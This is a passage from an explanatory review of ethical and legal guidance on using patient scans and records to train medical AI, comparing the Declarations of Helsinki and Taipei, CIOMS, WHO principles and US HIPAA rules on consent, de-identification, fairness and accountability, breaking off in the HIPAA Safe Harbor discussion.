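# Ethical guidelines for data in medical AI research: what the main frameworks require and where they diverge

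## From hospital scan to AI training data: the decisions that guidance covers

Medical AI research uses patient records, test results and scans to build software that detects or predicts disease. In imaging, the software is usually a model, a program that has learned from many past examples to recognise, say, a collapsed lung on an X-ray. The examples come from hospitals, which created them to treat patients. Training a model on them is a secondary use, meaning a use of health data for a purpose other than the care that produced them. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, write that secondary use has become the norm in the field.

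Guidance on turning hospital scans into AI training data mainly covers four questions: whether patients consented, whether they can be identified from the data, whether the data and the resulting model are fair to different groups of patients, and who is accountable for the outcome. *Ethics by Design* (Khan and Khan, 2025) states that medical imaging has no universally accepted ethical framework for its data. *Artificial intelligence-related health research*, published by the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2026, adds that institutions may work from outdated or conflicting standards. Chest X-rays are a convenient example because they are the most common imaging examination in the world and several research teams have published how they turned a hospital's X-rays into training data.

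### From the X-ray room to the research team

A doctor orders an X-ray, a radiographer takes it, and the machine writes a DICOM file. This standard format for medical images stores the picture with a header of data about the patient, scanner and examination. Some machines also print text into the picture itself, occasionally including the patient's name or date of birth. The file goes to the hospital's image archive. A radiologist reads the image and dictates a report, which goes into the patient's record.

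Everything up to here serves the patient's care, but the hospital has already made two decisions that matter later: what it tells patients about further uses of their scans, and who may open the archive. The hospital is the custodian, the organisation that holds a dataset and is responsible for who may use it. Lutz de Araujo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging Data Calls for a Thoughtful and Collaborative Approach*, note that radiographers, radiologists, referring doctors and IT staff all handle the scan, each with their own duties, and that health systems generally do not tell patients fully what happens to their data.

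Extraction begins when researchers ask for scans. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers did this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They searched the hospital's records for everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays and reports from the same years. This produced 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 people.

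The research team proposes how much data to take and from whom, and an ethics committee (an independent body that reviews research on people or their data; in the United States, an institutional review board) approves the plan or sends it back. Some of the selection happens by accident. *The Trials and Tribulations of Assembling Large Medical Imaging Datasets* (Magudia, Bridge and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that wanted 23,186 abdominal CT scans from three affiliated hospitals. The work took three months and at least 300 hours of a radiologist's, a data scientist's and a software engineer's time. The team started from a registry list of 1.7 million examinations. At one hospital, the registry's patient and examination numbers did not match the archive's format, and the team had to repair them for 10,089 scans. A team in more of a hurry might have unintentionally excluded a large share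 of that hospital's patients.

### Whether to ask the patient

The ethics committee also rules on consent. Specific consent is agreement to one described study. Broad consent is agreement to a range of future research under stated governance rules. The 500,000 volunteers of UK Biobank, a British research collection, gave broad consent and may withdraw at any time. Under an opt-out, researchers use the data unless the person objects, which protects choice only if the person has heard of the plan and has a real way to refuse. A waiver of consent is permission from an ethics committee or similar body to use data without asking the people concerned.

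The Boston committee granted a waiver for MIMIC-CXR, on the grounds that the project did not affect anyone's care and that the team had removed all protected health information. That is fairly typical of the big public collections. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) reports the ethics review and consent arrangements for several of them. Stanford Hospital's committee waived consent for the CheXpert dataset. A committee approved Open-I, from Indiana, but its source publication describes no consent procedure. The source publication for the newer and larger ReXGradient-160K mentions neither a committee nor consent. A committee may still have reviewed a project when the publication doesn't mention it, but an outsider cannot check.

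A single model can use data collected under several of these arrangements. *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection* used breast scans from multiple hospitals. The Cambridge patients had all consented as participants in one of two clinical trials. Committees in Aachen and Zurich waived consent because the hospitals had anonymised the scans. The Duke University scans required no consent because they were already public. Some projects don't need ethics committee approval either. *Automated quality assurance of rigid brain CT/MR image registration* needed no formal approval under its institution's guidance because it used no identifiable patient information. In most of these cases, consent was not required because someone had judged that the data no longer identified the patients.

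### Whether anyone can tell whose scan it is

A direct identifier, such as a name or medical record number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier does so only in combination with others. For example, age, weight, examination date and hospital name may together fit a single patient. Data are de-identified when someone has removed or altered identifiers to the standard of a named law or rule. It matters which rule was used, because rules differ on which identifiers must be removed or altered. MIMIC-CXR follows the "Safe Harbor" standard of HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

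In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the identifiers, and someone holds the means to link the code back to the person. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person from them by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Re-identification means linking de-identified data back to the person they concern.

The categories overlap. Lutz de Araujo and colleagues note that hospitals usually replace identifiers with codes so that they can trace a scan back if necessary. A file coded this way can meet the American standard and still count as pseudonymised in Europe. WHO points out that the General Data Protection Regulation covers pseudonymised data but not anonymous data.

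Engineers remove identifying details from the header, picture and report, but no method catches everything. The custodian and the research team make the ethical decisions about which standard to meet, who keeps the code and which indirect identifiers to leave in. The decision about indirect identifiers involves a trade-off between privacy and fairness. In *ReXGradient-160K*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) released 160,000 chest X-ray examinations with data fields that include sex, ethnic group, age and weight. Removing those fields would make the patients harder to find, but nobody could then use the dataset to check whether a model works equally well for different ethnic groups.

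### Labels, training and fairness

Most diagnostic models learn from images paired with the right answer, called a label. Few teams can afford to have radiologists label everything. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes how Stanford's researchers labelled CheXpert, a set of more than 223,000 chest X-rays. A rule-based program extracted 14 findings from the written reports, and radiologists labelled only 200 examinations for validation and 500 for the final test. Labels made this way leave out any findings missing from the original reports.

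The research team or the developer chooses who labels the data, and this choice can give outsiders access to it. *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning*, a tutorial for clinicians, advises that the research team do the labelling, and warns that using cloud services to help may require further approval from the institution. Many AI projects instead pay crowd workers, people who do small tasks through an online platform. WHO notes that it is unclear whether these workers count as research participants themselves and so receive the protection that participants are given.

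In training, fairness applies to both the dataset and the model. A dataset is fair if its patients resemble the people on whom doctors will use the model and its labels are about as accurate for every group. A model is fair if it works about as well for every group; for instance, it should not miss pneumonia more often in women than in men. A fair dataset does not guarantee a fair model, or the reverse. The training part of ReXGradient-160K is 49.0% male and 49.5% female, but a model trained on it could still do worse on women if the reports behind the labels were less accurate for them. Whoever assembles the dataset decides its make-up. The developer decides whether to test the finished model on each group, which is the only way to know whether it is fair.

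### Transfer, release and accountability

The developer is often a different organisation from the hospital. *MedImageInsight for Thoracic Cavity Health Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025), for example, describes a model tuned partly on X-rays from partner hospitals in India and the United Kingdom, with identifiers removed. The custodian decides whether to share data and on what terms, sometimes with help from a data access committee that vets requests. The custodian can send copies under a contract or offer a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which approved users analyse data without taking them away.

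Lutz de Araujo and colleagues think the case for sharing is strongest when the risk of re-identification is low, even after the data are combined with other datasets; access is controlled under a licence; nobody has a special incentive to attempt re-identification; the purpose is healthcare; and society benefits. The list is sensible, but it leaves out whether the patients agreed. Four of the seven authors hold shares in Segmed, an imaging-data company. Data have also been transferred with much less scrutiny. According to WHO, Britain's National Health Service passed identifiable patient records to DeepMind, an AI company, without explicit consent or approval from an ethics committee. Both parties maintained that consent was implied.

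Some custodians go further and publish their data. Anyone who wants MIMIC-CXR must register, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to re-identify patients. The US National Institutes of Health's chest X-rays, 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, are open to public download. Ethical review tends to decrease after release, so the decision to publish may be the last one that a committee examines. *CXR-LLaVA*, which presents a model that interprets chest X-rays in words, needed no ethics approval because all 592,580 of its images came from public collections.

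Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain what happened to the data, put right what went wrong and bear the consequences. WHO recounts a case from New Zealand that shows how hard this becomes after data is released. A researcher received chest X-rays from a public health service for a project that a university ethics committee had approved, removed the identifiers, and made the collection available to researchers worldwide under a data agreement. A later project found that individual X-rays could be linked, so anyone with identifiable data on the same patients could have re-identified them. A request was made to take the dataset down and stop the sharing, but removing a dataset from a website does not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The health service's current rules would not have allowed the release.

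Adebamowo and colleagues call one way that careful reviewers let such things through the "continuity trap". A reviewer sees one valid document, such as a consent form or a repository's approval, and stops asking whether its terms still fit a use that has since changed in purpose or population. They propose a short check, focused on the weakest point, when the data or the purpose has changed, rather than a full new review for every reuse. They support their case with argument and worked examples, not with data on how often the error occurs, but the New Zealand case fits it fairly well.

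### Four kinds of framework

The rules that bear on these decisions come from different authors and carry very different force.

| Kind | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional declaration | International bodies of doctors and research ethicists | Doctors, researchers, ethics committees | No legal penalty of its own; a committee may refuse approval, a journal may refuse the paper |
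| Binding law | Legislatures and regulators | Organisations that hold or use the data | Fines, orders to stop, sometimes lawsuits |
| Specialist-society statement | Committees of radiologists and other specialists | Members, their departments, companies that work with them | No formal penalty; criticism from colleagues |
| Consensus or reporting checklist | Panels of researchers, clinicians and editors, sometimes with patients | People who build datasets or publish studies | A journal may return the paper; otherwise little |

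The best-known declaration on stored health data is the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016), first adopted in 2002. Declarations gain legal force indirectly, through national law. Most countries have written international research ethics into their own laws, according to WHO, but most have not yet revised those laws or their national guidelines for AI. Declarations and laws also do not always agree. The Taipei text is under revision, and the programme of the World Medical Association's *Fourth Open Expert Meeting on the Revision of the WMA Declaration* (2026) includes a session on whether the European Union's plans for sharing health data conflict with the declaration.

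Specialist societies give guidance that is closer to daily work, and they phrase it as what people "should" do. *Machine learning in cardiovascular radiology*, a European society's position statement, says that projects should involve both medical and machine-learning experts. The American College of Radiology convened a workgroup on data sharing in 2019. Its report gives best practices for organisations that prepare data for AI developers, according to Health Imaging's *New ACR report identifies 3 pressing concerns when sharing patient imaging data*.

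Reporting checklists work differently because researchers use them to disclose what they did, not to get permission. A team can satisfy an item on consent by stating that it did not seek consent. All four kinds of guidance may apply to one project, and in a study across several hospitals, each local ethics committee may enforce its own version.

### The example: 100,000 chest X-rays

A hospital holds 100,000 chest X-rays and their written reports, collected over ten years of patient care. A company asks for the images and reports to train a diagnostic model.

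Requests on this scale are realistic. A private company, Gradient Health, supplied the 160,000 X-ray examinations in ReXGradient-160K, which came from 109,487 patients at 79 sites in three American health systems. Two of the paper's five authors founded the company and hold equity in it. There are fewer patients than examinations because some patients are X-rayed more than once. ReXGradient-160K has about 1.5 examinations per patient and MIMIC-CXR about 3.5, so at those rates 100,000 examinations would come from roughly 29,000 to 68,000 people.

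The example does not specify the country, what the hospital told its patients at the time, who would remove the identifiers and keep any code linking the scans to patients, or whether the company would receive copies or work inside the hospital's own system.

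## International ethical guidance: Helsinki, Taipei, CIOMS and the World Health Organization

Some guidance applies whichever country the hospital is in. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, maintains the Declaration of Helsinki, on medical research, and the Declaration of Taipei, on health databases. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which WHO and UNESCO set up in 1949, publishes longer and more practical guidelines. WHO has also written guidance specifically on AI. All of them give patients some say over secondary use of their data. They differ on what to do when nobody asked patients for consent at the time, as is usual with old hospital scans.

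### Helsinki and stored data

The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 to protect people from unethical medical experiments. According to *Linking the Declarations of Helsinki and of Taipei* (Kurihara, Baroutsou and colleagues, 2020), the 2000 revision extended the declaration to research on identifiable data, and the 2008 revision made researchers justify any waiver of consent for such research to an ethics committee.

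The current version of the Declaration of Helsinki dates from October 2024, and its paragraph 32 governs stored data. Researchers must obtain participants' free and informed consent to collect, process and store identifiable or re-identifiable data, and for any foreseeable secondary use. Researchers who collect data for multiple and indefinite uses should also follow the Declaration of Taipei, and an ethics committee must approve the database and monitor its use. Where consent is "impossible or impracticable to obtain", secondary research on stored data may go ahead only if an ethics committee approves it.

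The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) gives the drafting workgroup's reasons for the change. It began with complaints, especially at a regional meeting in Tel Aviv, that the declaration had too little on personal data stored after trials, given the arrival of AI and the risk of re-identification. The meeting was about big data, machine learning and AI, according to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). Some commenters opposed any reference to the Declaration of Taipei, but the workgroup kept it because too few researchers knew the risks of data collection and because it could not fit Taipei's requirements into Helsinki.

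Helsinki's reference to Taipei closed a gap that Kurihara and colleagues had pointed out four years earlier. Helsinki did not then mention Taipei, even though Taipei supplemented it, so researchers who never set out to build a database might not know that rules for databases existed. The group also wanted researchers to ask for consent to secondary use separately from consent to the study, so that a patient could join a trial and still refuse to have the data shared, but paragraph 32 does not require this.

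The World Medical Association workgroup also argued over the word "re-identifiable". At a meeting in Washington, someone objected that the word was redundant because nearly all de-identified data can now be re-identified, but the workgroup voted to keep it as a warning to researchers. Paragraph 32 covers an X-ray file with a code that the hospital can trace back to a patient. It is less clear whether it covers a file without a code, because the paragraph sets no threshold for how difficult re-identification has to be.

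It is unclear how paragraph 32 of the Declaration of Helsinki applies to hospital archives. The 2013 version required doctors to seek consent for medical research using identifiable data, including reuse. The 2024 version requires consent "from research participants", and the workgroup explained that it meant data from those participants, not existing electronic health records. Someone who had an X-ray for a bad cough was not a research participant when the hospital took it. Paragraph 1 still brings research using identifiable data under the declaration, and the sentence about ethics committee approval is not limited to data from participants. So a committee probably has to approve the use, but it is less clear than in 2013 that researchers must first try to get consent. This is odd because the revision was written with AI in mind, and the big chest X-ray collections came from ordinary care.

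The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki is stronger on accountability than the 2013 version, which was written for doctors and encouraged others to follow it. The World Medical Association now holds that all individuals, teams and organisations in medical research should uphold the principles, which includes a company training a diagnostic model. Researchers remain responsible for protecting participants even when participants have consented. On fairness, researchers should consider how benefits, risks and burdens are distributed, and under-represented groups should have appropriate access to research. Neither fairness provision mentions datasets, though both could reasonably apply to them.

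### Taipei: what counts as valid consent

Taipei fits hospital archives better. Paragraph 3 covers the collection, storage and use of identifiable data "beyond the individual care of patients", whether or not the patients joined a study. The declaration is not limited to research because the World Medical Association concluded that the main risks might come from commercial, administrative or political uses of health data rather than from science, according to its explanatory page, *Declaration of Taipei*. A company therefore cannot avoid the declaration by calling its work product development. However, paragraph 7 mainly addresses doctors and only encourages others to adopt the principles, so in practice the duty falls on the hospital's doctors.

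Paragraph 11 of the Declaration of Taipei requires participation to be voluntary, and requires specific consent when data are collected for a particular project. Paragraph 12 covers databases that serve many future uses, which is closer to what AI developers usually want. Consent to such a database is valid only if people have been adequately informed about its purpose, contents, risks, access rules, privacy protections and governance. They must also be told about the return of results, including incidental findings (something medically relevant that researchers come across by chance), and about their rights under the declaration. Where relevant, they must be told about commercial use, benefit sharing, intellectual property and transfers to other institutions or countries. They must also know that if the data are made non-identifiable, they may be unable to find out what happens to the data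 and will no longer be able to withdraw.

This is a demanding form of broad consent. A line on an admission form stating that the hospital may use records for research would not meet its requirements. Kurihara and colleagues also distinguish "valid" consent in Taipei's sense from blanket consent, which permits anything.

Paragraph 15 of the Declaration of Taipei lets people change their consent or withdraw their identifiable data at any time without reprisal, and it applies to future use of the data. A hospital can delete someone's X-ray from a dataset, but a model already trained on it still exists. The World Medical Association's 2016 text does not address whether running or selling that model counts as a future use of the data.

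### When Taipei allows use without consent

The Declaration of Taipei allows consent to be waived only under paragraph 16. There must be "a clearly identified, serious and immediate threat" to the population's health, anonymous data must be inadequate, and an independent ethics committee should confirm that each exceptional case is justified. An epidemic could qualify, but developing a somewhat better detector for collapsed lungs could not. The cost or difficulty of contacting patients can justify a waiver under Helsinki but not under Taipei.

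Paragraph 19 of the Declaration of Taipei requires an ethics committee to approve both the creation of a database and the use of its data, and gives the committee the right to monitor what happens afterwards. The committee must also check whether the original consent covers the planned use or whether "other measures" are needed to protect the donor. That phrase is weak grounds for going ahead without consent, even with good safeguards, because the World Medical Association asks readers to apply each paragraph in light of the others, and a general waiver in paragraph 19 would make paragraph 16 almost redundant.

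Paragraph 6 offers a better route to using data without consent. It rules out any national or international requirement that reduces the declaration's protections, but it makes an exception for a national law "adopted through a democratic process in respect of human rights". Such a law may authorise other procedures to protect people's dignity, autonomy and privacy, provided that strict data protection rules are in place. Paragraph 21 is consistent with this, since it refers to "appropriate consent or other legal basis". A country could therefore pass a law that replaces consent with an opt-out, as the European Union has done for some uses. A hospital cannot rely on paragraph 6 if it drops consent on its own initiative or because a contract with a company requires it. The declaration does not specify who judges whether a law meets the test, so a government will presumably decide that its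 own law does.

### Governance, and the limit to identifiable data

Paragraph 20 of the Declaration of Taipei sets four principles for running a database: individuals' rights prevail over the interests of science and of everyone else involved; relevant information is public; custodians consult the people and communities concerned; and custodians are accessible and responsive. Paragraph 21 turns these into thirteen arrangements that every database must have, including ones for storage time, destruction, access, security and complaints. The declaration also requires the custodian to name who is responsible for governance and to plan for closure or a change of ownership. Such a plan matters for AI because a start-up that holds 100,000 X-rays may well be bought or go bankrupt.

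There is less on fairness. Custodians must prevent discrimination and protect communities' interests, especially in sharing benefits, but they need not check whether a dataset represents the patients doctors will use a model on.

All these protections apply only to identifiable data, and Taipei does not define "identifiable". This gives custodians an incentive to strip detail from their data. A hospital that removes enough from its X-rays can argue that the declaration no longer requires it to seek consent, inform patients or answer to anyone. The Boston committee's waiver for MIMIC-CXR rested partly on similar reasoning, although the committee was working under American rules.

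The counterargument is that the hospital has to collect, store and process identifiable scans before it has anonymous ones. Kurihara and colleagues regard data generated in daily care as outside both declarations. But they note that commercial organisations increasingly prepare anonymised or coded datasets under contract with hospitals, and hold that doctors' duties under Taipei apply to that processing. Several members of the group worked for drug companies and its stated aim was to facilitate data-driven research, so they were unlikely to be looking for reasons to obstruct it. Their reading would also explain why paragraph 12 of Taipei requires a warning about lost rights before the data become non-identifiable. Still, Taipei does not explicitly require consent for removing identifiers, and a custodian who wants the narrower reading can find support for it.

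### CIOMS: waivers and the informed opt-out

CIOMS published the current version of its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* in 2016. Guideline 10 sets three general conditions under which an ethics committee may waive consent: the research would not be feasible or practicable without the waiver, it has important social value, and it poses no more than minimal risk to participants. The committee should first consider whether researchers could modify the consent process so that people still understand the general nature of the study and can decide whether to take part.

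These conditions apply to data that carry a name or a code, and also to data that nobody can link to a person, which Taipei does not cover. For unlinkable data, two of the conditions are met almost automatically, because researchers cannot contact people they cannot identify and CIOMS treats the risk as minimal. Social value is then the only real test, and it allows a committee to ask what an anonymous dataset is for.

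CIOMS Guideline 12 covers stored data. If researchers collected the data for research, they need specific or broad consent. If the data come from routine clinical care, the guideline calls for an informed opt-out. For the opt-out, CIOMS requires that patients be aware of the procedure, receive sufficient information, be told that they can withdraw their data, and have a genuine possibility to object.

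The guideline's main text states that an opt-out "must be used" for such data, while the commentary below it states that one "can be used" where there is no broad consent. The commentary is surely closer to what was intended, since it would be strange to forbid a hospital from asking for consent. Researchers need explicit consent instead in three situations: when the research poses more than minimal risk to individuals, when it uses "controversial or high-impact techniques", and when it takes place in contexts of heightened vulnerability. An ethics committee decides whether any of these applies. For tissue samples, CIOMS gives immortal cell lines as an example of a controversial technique. It gives no example for data, so each committee has to decide whether training a commercial diagnostic model counts as one.

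An opt-out works best for scans that the hospital has yet to take. It is much harder to run for ten years of old X-rays from patients who were told nothing about research. For such archives, Guideline 12 applies the same three waiver conditions, and the usual justification for a waiver is that finding the patients would be impracticable or prohibitively expensive. One of its examples is a review of records from a time when hospitals did not usually seek consent for research.

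CIOMS is also more sceptical of anonymisation than Taipei. It says custodians may give researchers only anonymised or coded data and must keep the key to the code themselves. But its commentary calls complete anonymisation "increasingly illusory", because people can match large datasets against each other, and concludes that patients' ability to have their data removed becomes more important as anonymisation gets harder. A hospital that keeps the key can find and remove a patient's X-rays on request, but keeping it also makes the scans easier to trace back to patients.

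Broad consent under CIOMS resembles Taipei's version. The consent form should specify the databank's purpose, how long it will keep data, who will manage access, what uses are foreseeable and whether any are commercial. RAPS's account of the guidelines, *ethical guidelines for human research revised*, calls broad consent "in essence" a "consent for governance", meaning that adequate governance substitutes for the control people lose over their data. Weak governance therefore undermines the consent too, because governance is most of what people agreed to.

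### Where the three texts disagree

The differences are easiest to see for X-rays that a hospital took for ordinary care.

| Question | Helsinki, 2024 | Taipei, 2016 | CIOMS, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the normal rule? | Unclear, since the duty to obtain consent refers to research participants | Consent, after the information in paragraph 12 if uses are indefinite | Informed opt-out, with explicit consent in three situations |
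| When may researchers go ahead without it? | Consent is impossible or impracticable and a committee approves | Serious and immediate threat to health, or a national law with other safeguards | Impracticable otherwise, important social value, minimal risk, and a committee approves |
| Do the rules cover coded scans? | Yes, as re-identifiable data | Yes, if they remain identifiable | Yes |
| Do they cover anonymous scans? | No | No | Yes, though the conditions are easy to meet |

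The two sides of the consent dispute have different ideas of control. In paragraph 9, the World Medical Association bases consent on people's right to control the use of their personal data. A patient who says nothing, perhaps because they never saw the notice, has not exercised that control. CIOMS agrees that people must in principle authorise future use, but counts an informed patient's silence as a kind of authorisation. It adds that the vast majority of people do not object to research on their data for the common good. The guideline gives no figures for this, and a hospital can learn little from the majority's attitude about the particular patient who would have refused.

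A better argument for an opt-out is the one CIOMS makes about compulsory disease registries, that leaving people out can distort the results and that fairness requires the burdens of research to be spread across the population. The same problem could affect imaging data. If the hospital writes to 50,000 patients and uses only the scans of those who reply, it will probably miss many who have moved, are very ill or do not read the language of the letter. A model trained on the remaining scans might work less well for these groups. A consent requirement can therefore make a dataset less fair, though measuring the effect would require comparing patients who reply with those who do not.

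Much of the disagreement depends on how well an opt-out works in practice. If most patients have seen the notice and can refuse in a minute, an opt-out is fairly close to the consent Taipei requires. If the notice is one paragraph on a website that few patients visit, the hospital in effect has a waiver of consent without a committee's decision. CIOMS's four conditions rule out the second arrangement, but someone has to check that hospitals meet them.

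### A test case: consent in an app's terms of service

Researchers sometimes cite Guideline 12 for arrangements that it does not clearly support. *When Users Log Mood After Assessment* (Alkhamees, 2026) used data from 25,555 adults who had recorded their moods on Talbinah, a commercial mental health platform in Saudi Arabia. It tested whether these records could detect likely depression or anxiety, as measured by standard questionnaires. Neither a count of negative moods nor any of four machine-learning models did well enough for screening.

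Users had agreed to research on their de-identified data by accepting the platform's terms of service when they registered, and nobody asked them again. Alkhamees writes that this "aligns with" Guideline 12 and with Saudi guidance on secondary use, but admits that it is a "lower-friction consent model" than asking for consent to each study. The paper lists this as a genuine ethical limitation of the study.

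Guideline 12 offers three ways to justify the arrangement. The first is broad consent, which CIOMS requires researchers to obtain in the same way as consent to a study. They must use plain language, give people enough time and a chance to ask questions, and make sure they have understood. The form must also specify the items described above, including any commercial use. Accepting an app's terms of service at sign-up normally involves none of this, and the paper does not report that Talbinah's terms covered the required items.

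The platform could instead argue that it ran an informed opt-out. That would require a genuine possibility to object, and Alkhamees describes no way to refuse research and still use the app. Someone who must accept the terms to get help with depression is not in a good position to object. The opt-out also applies to data from routine clinical care, and a self-help app may or may not count as that. In the group with depression scores, 81.4% screened positive, and depression may be a context of heightened vulnerability, in which case the guideline calls for explicit consent.

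The only remaining option is a waiver of consent. A committee might have granted one, because the study had low physical risk, used coded data and addressed a useful question. But the committee would have had to find that asking users for consent was impracticable, and an app can send its users a message. The paper does not mention a waiver.

The CIOMS guidelines do support one part of the claim, because they allow researchers to use stored data without new consent for every study if the use falls within a valid earlier consent. They do not treat acceptance of terms of service as valid consent, and the paper gives too little information to show that it was valid in this case. The paper also cites the guidelines under the title of an older edition, which covered "biomedical" research.

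The platform's own research ethics committee approved the study. Alkhamees, a founder of Talbinah with a financial interest in it, was not a member and took no part in the decision. The committee had external members, and Qassim University's review board confirmed that it was the right body to review the study. These facts are reassuring, and Alkhamees disclosed them all, but an outside committee would have been better placed to ask whether users had really agreed.

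The paper describes the data as fully de-identified, yet a scrambled user identifier linked each person's records across three tables. If the platform keeps the original identifiers and the scrambling method, it can recreate the scrambled identifiers and find the person. CIOMS defines data linked to a person by a code as identifiable. One study cannot show how often researchers make this kind of claim, but this one shows that a paper can say its work "aligns with" guidance without anyone having to check the conditions one by one.

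### WHO's principles for AI

In June 2021, WHO published guidance with six principles for AI in health. AI should protect human autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; be transparent, explainable and intelligible; come with clear responsibility and accountability; be inclusive and equitable; and be responsive and sustainable. The principles apply at every stage, from data collection to clinical use. Consent falls mainly under autonomy, and dataset quality and make-up mainly under equity.

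WHO later applied the principles to large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as an X-ray and a doctor's question, and produce text or other outputs. Its guidance on training data is more concrete. WHO wants developers to follow best-practice data protection rules when collecting data, assess the effects on data protection, and be open about the data they used. The data should be up to date and suited to the setting where people will use the model. WHO also warns that ever-larger datasets may increase bias, and says data workers should receive fair pay and support.

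WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* assigns responsibility during development to the developer and says governments must pass and enforce data protection laws. It also recommends that governments provide public datasets and computing power on condition that users follow ethical principles. This gives governments some influence over companies that would otherwise ignore voluntary guidance. These measures do not settle whether a hospital must ask patients before sharing their scans.

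Such lists are easy to criticize because principles that aren't ranked can describe a conflict but not resolve it. For the hospital with 100,000 X-rays, autonomy would be a reason to ask the patients, the public interest a reason to use the scans, and equity a reason to include people who would never answer a letter. Everyone on the hospital's board could accept all six principles and still vote differently. A company could also quote whichever principle suits it.

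Broad principles are meant to leave decisions to ethics committees, which know the local facts, but a committee still needs a basis for its decision. The more detailed documents provide one. Helsinki and Taipei both rank individual rights above the interests of science. A committee can compare a consent form with the ten items in Taipei's paragraph 12 and reject it for leaving out commercial use. It can also refuse an opt-out that patients have never heard of, or a plan to give the company the key to the code. The four opt-out conditions were specific enough to show what was missing from the Saudi study's account of consent.

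So the objection holds for WHO's six principles but mostly fails for the declarations and CIOMS, which are definite but can conflict. Taipei does not allow research on an archive of coded X-rays without consent, an emergency or a special law. CIOMS allows the committee to waive consent if it accepts that the research is valuable and that asking for consent would be difficult. A hospital can choose whichever document permits its research, and no international body has the power to stop it.

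### The revision of Taipei

The World Medical Association could remove some of these conflicts when it revises the Declaration of Taipei. It appointed a workgroup in April 2025 to start the revision and planned regional meetings followed by open consultations. Experts met in Taipei in December 2025, São Paulo in March 2026, Vatican City in June and Oslo in September.

According to the World Patients Alliance (2026), its chair Andrew Spiegel asked the São Paulo meeting for clearer guidance on using data to develop and train AI, and for stronger safeguards even when the data are de-identified. The alliance represents more than 733 organisations in 140 countries. Spiegel's second request addresses the main gap in the 2016 text. If the association agreed to it, removing names from a scan would no longer take the scan outside the declaration. He also said that patients support responsible use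 but want to know who uses their data and to be able to change their minds without losing care. The alliance is an advocacy group and gave no survey results to support this account of what patients want.

For the Vatican meeting, the World Medical Association's *3rd Open Expert Meeting on the Revision of the Declaration of Taipei* (2026) asked speakers in one session to propose clearer duties on equity for custodians and researchers. Another session looked at how communities that contribute data could share in the benefits. Afterwards, the World Medical Association's *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026) reported that participants had discussed the under-representation of vulnerable and marginalised groups. A duty to check which groups are missing from a dataset would be new to the Declaration of Taipei.

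The World Medical Association called its Oslo meeting "The tension between consent, the common good and trust in public authorities". Speakers from the Nordic countries, which make extensive use of national health registries, had to explain how they justify this use and what safeguards can work beyond consent. Another session, on paragraph 16, covered when it would be acceptable to waive consent in an immediate crisis. The programme also included the European opt-out and American regulation. If the workgroup accepts the Nordic approach, Taipei will move towards CIOMS. If the workgroup keeps consent as the rule, it will at least have to explain what hospitals should do with scans they already hold.

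The workgroup met in private after the Oslo sessions. The World Medical Association has since listed a further meeting, *The Fifth Open Expert Meeting on the Revision of the WMA Declaration*, so the discussion is not over. The Helsinki revision took about two and a half years and involved eight regional and topical meetings and two rounds of public comment. The Taipei revision has had four meetings so far, and the 2016 text remains current in late 2026. A General Assembly adopted both versions so far, so the next version would normally need one too. The next assembly is on 20–23 October 2027 in Bangkok, according to the World Medical Association's *Current Events* page.

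## United States rules: HIPAA, the Common Rule and the Weill Cornell incident

Two sets of federal rules can cover research on American patients' scans. The HIPAA Privacy Rule controls what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with health information. The Common Rule covers research on people that the federal government conducts, funds or regulates. Both are binding, unlike the international guidance. A project can fall under one, both or neither.

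### Who has to follow them

HIPAA applies to "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and any hospital or doctor who handles standard transactions electronically. It also applies to their "business associates", the contractors who handle patient information for them. According to the US health department, HHS, HIPAA protects information about a person's health, care or payments if it identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. A company that wants X-rays to build its own product is usually neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so HIPAA mainly controls what the hospital may hand over and has much less control over what the company does with the data afterwards.

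If the hospital first de-identifies the X-rays to HIPAA's standard, the Privacy Rule no longer applies to them. It may then share them with anyone for any purpose, without asking patients and without a contract that forbids re-identification. Most of the protection HIPAA gives patients in AI research therefore depends on how the rule defines de-identification.

The Common Rule covers research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal agency that has adopted the rule, according to *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. A university team with a federal grant has to follow it. A company that pays for its own research on a private hospital's scans may not have to, in which case the rule does not require an ethics committee to review the project. State laws may still add protections.

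### Safe Harbor: the list of 18

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify data. Safe Harbor is the simpler one. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, set out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
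- all parts of dates except the year, and exact ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers, including serial numbers;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints;
- full-face photographs and "any comparable images", a phrase that matters for head scans, from which software can sometimes reconstruct a face;
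- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. HHS interprets this narrowly. A hospital has actual knowledge if it knows that a record gives the patient's occupation as "former president of the State University", but not if it has merely read studies showing that researchers can re-identify health records.

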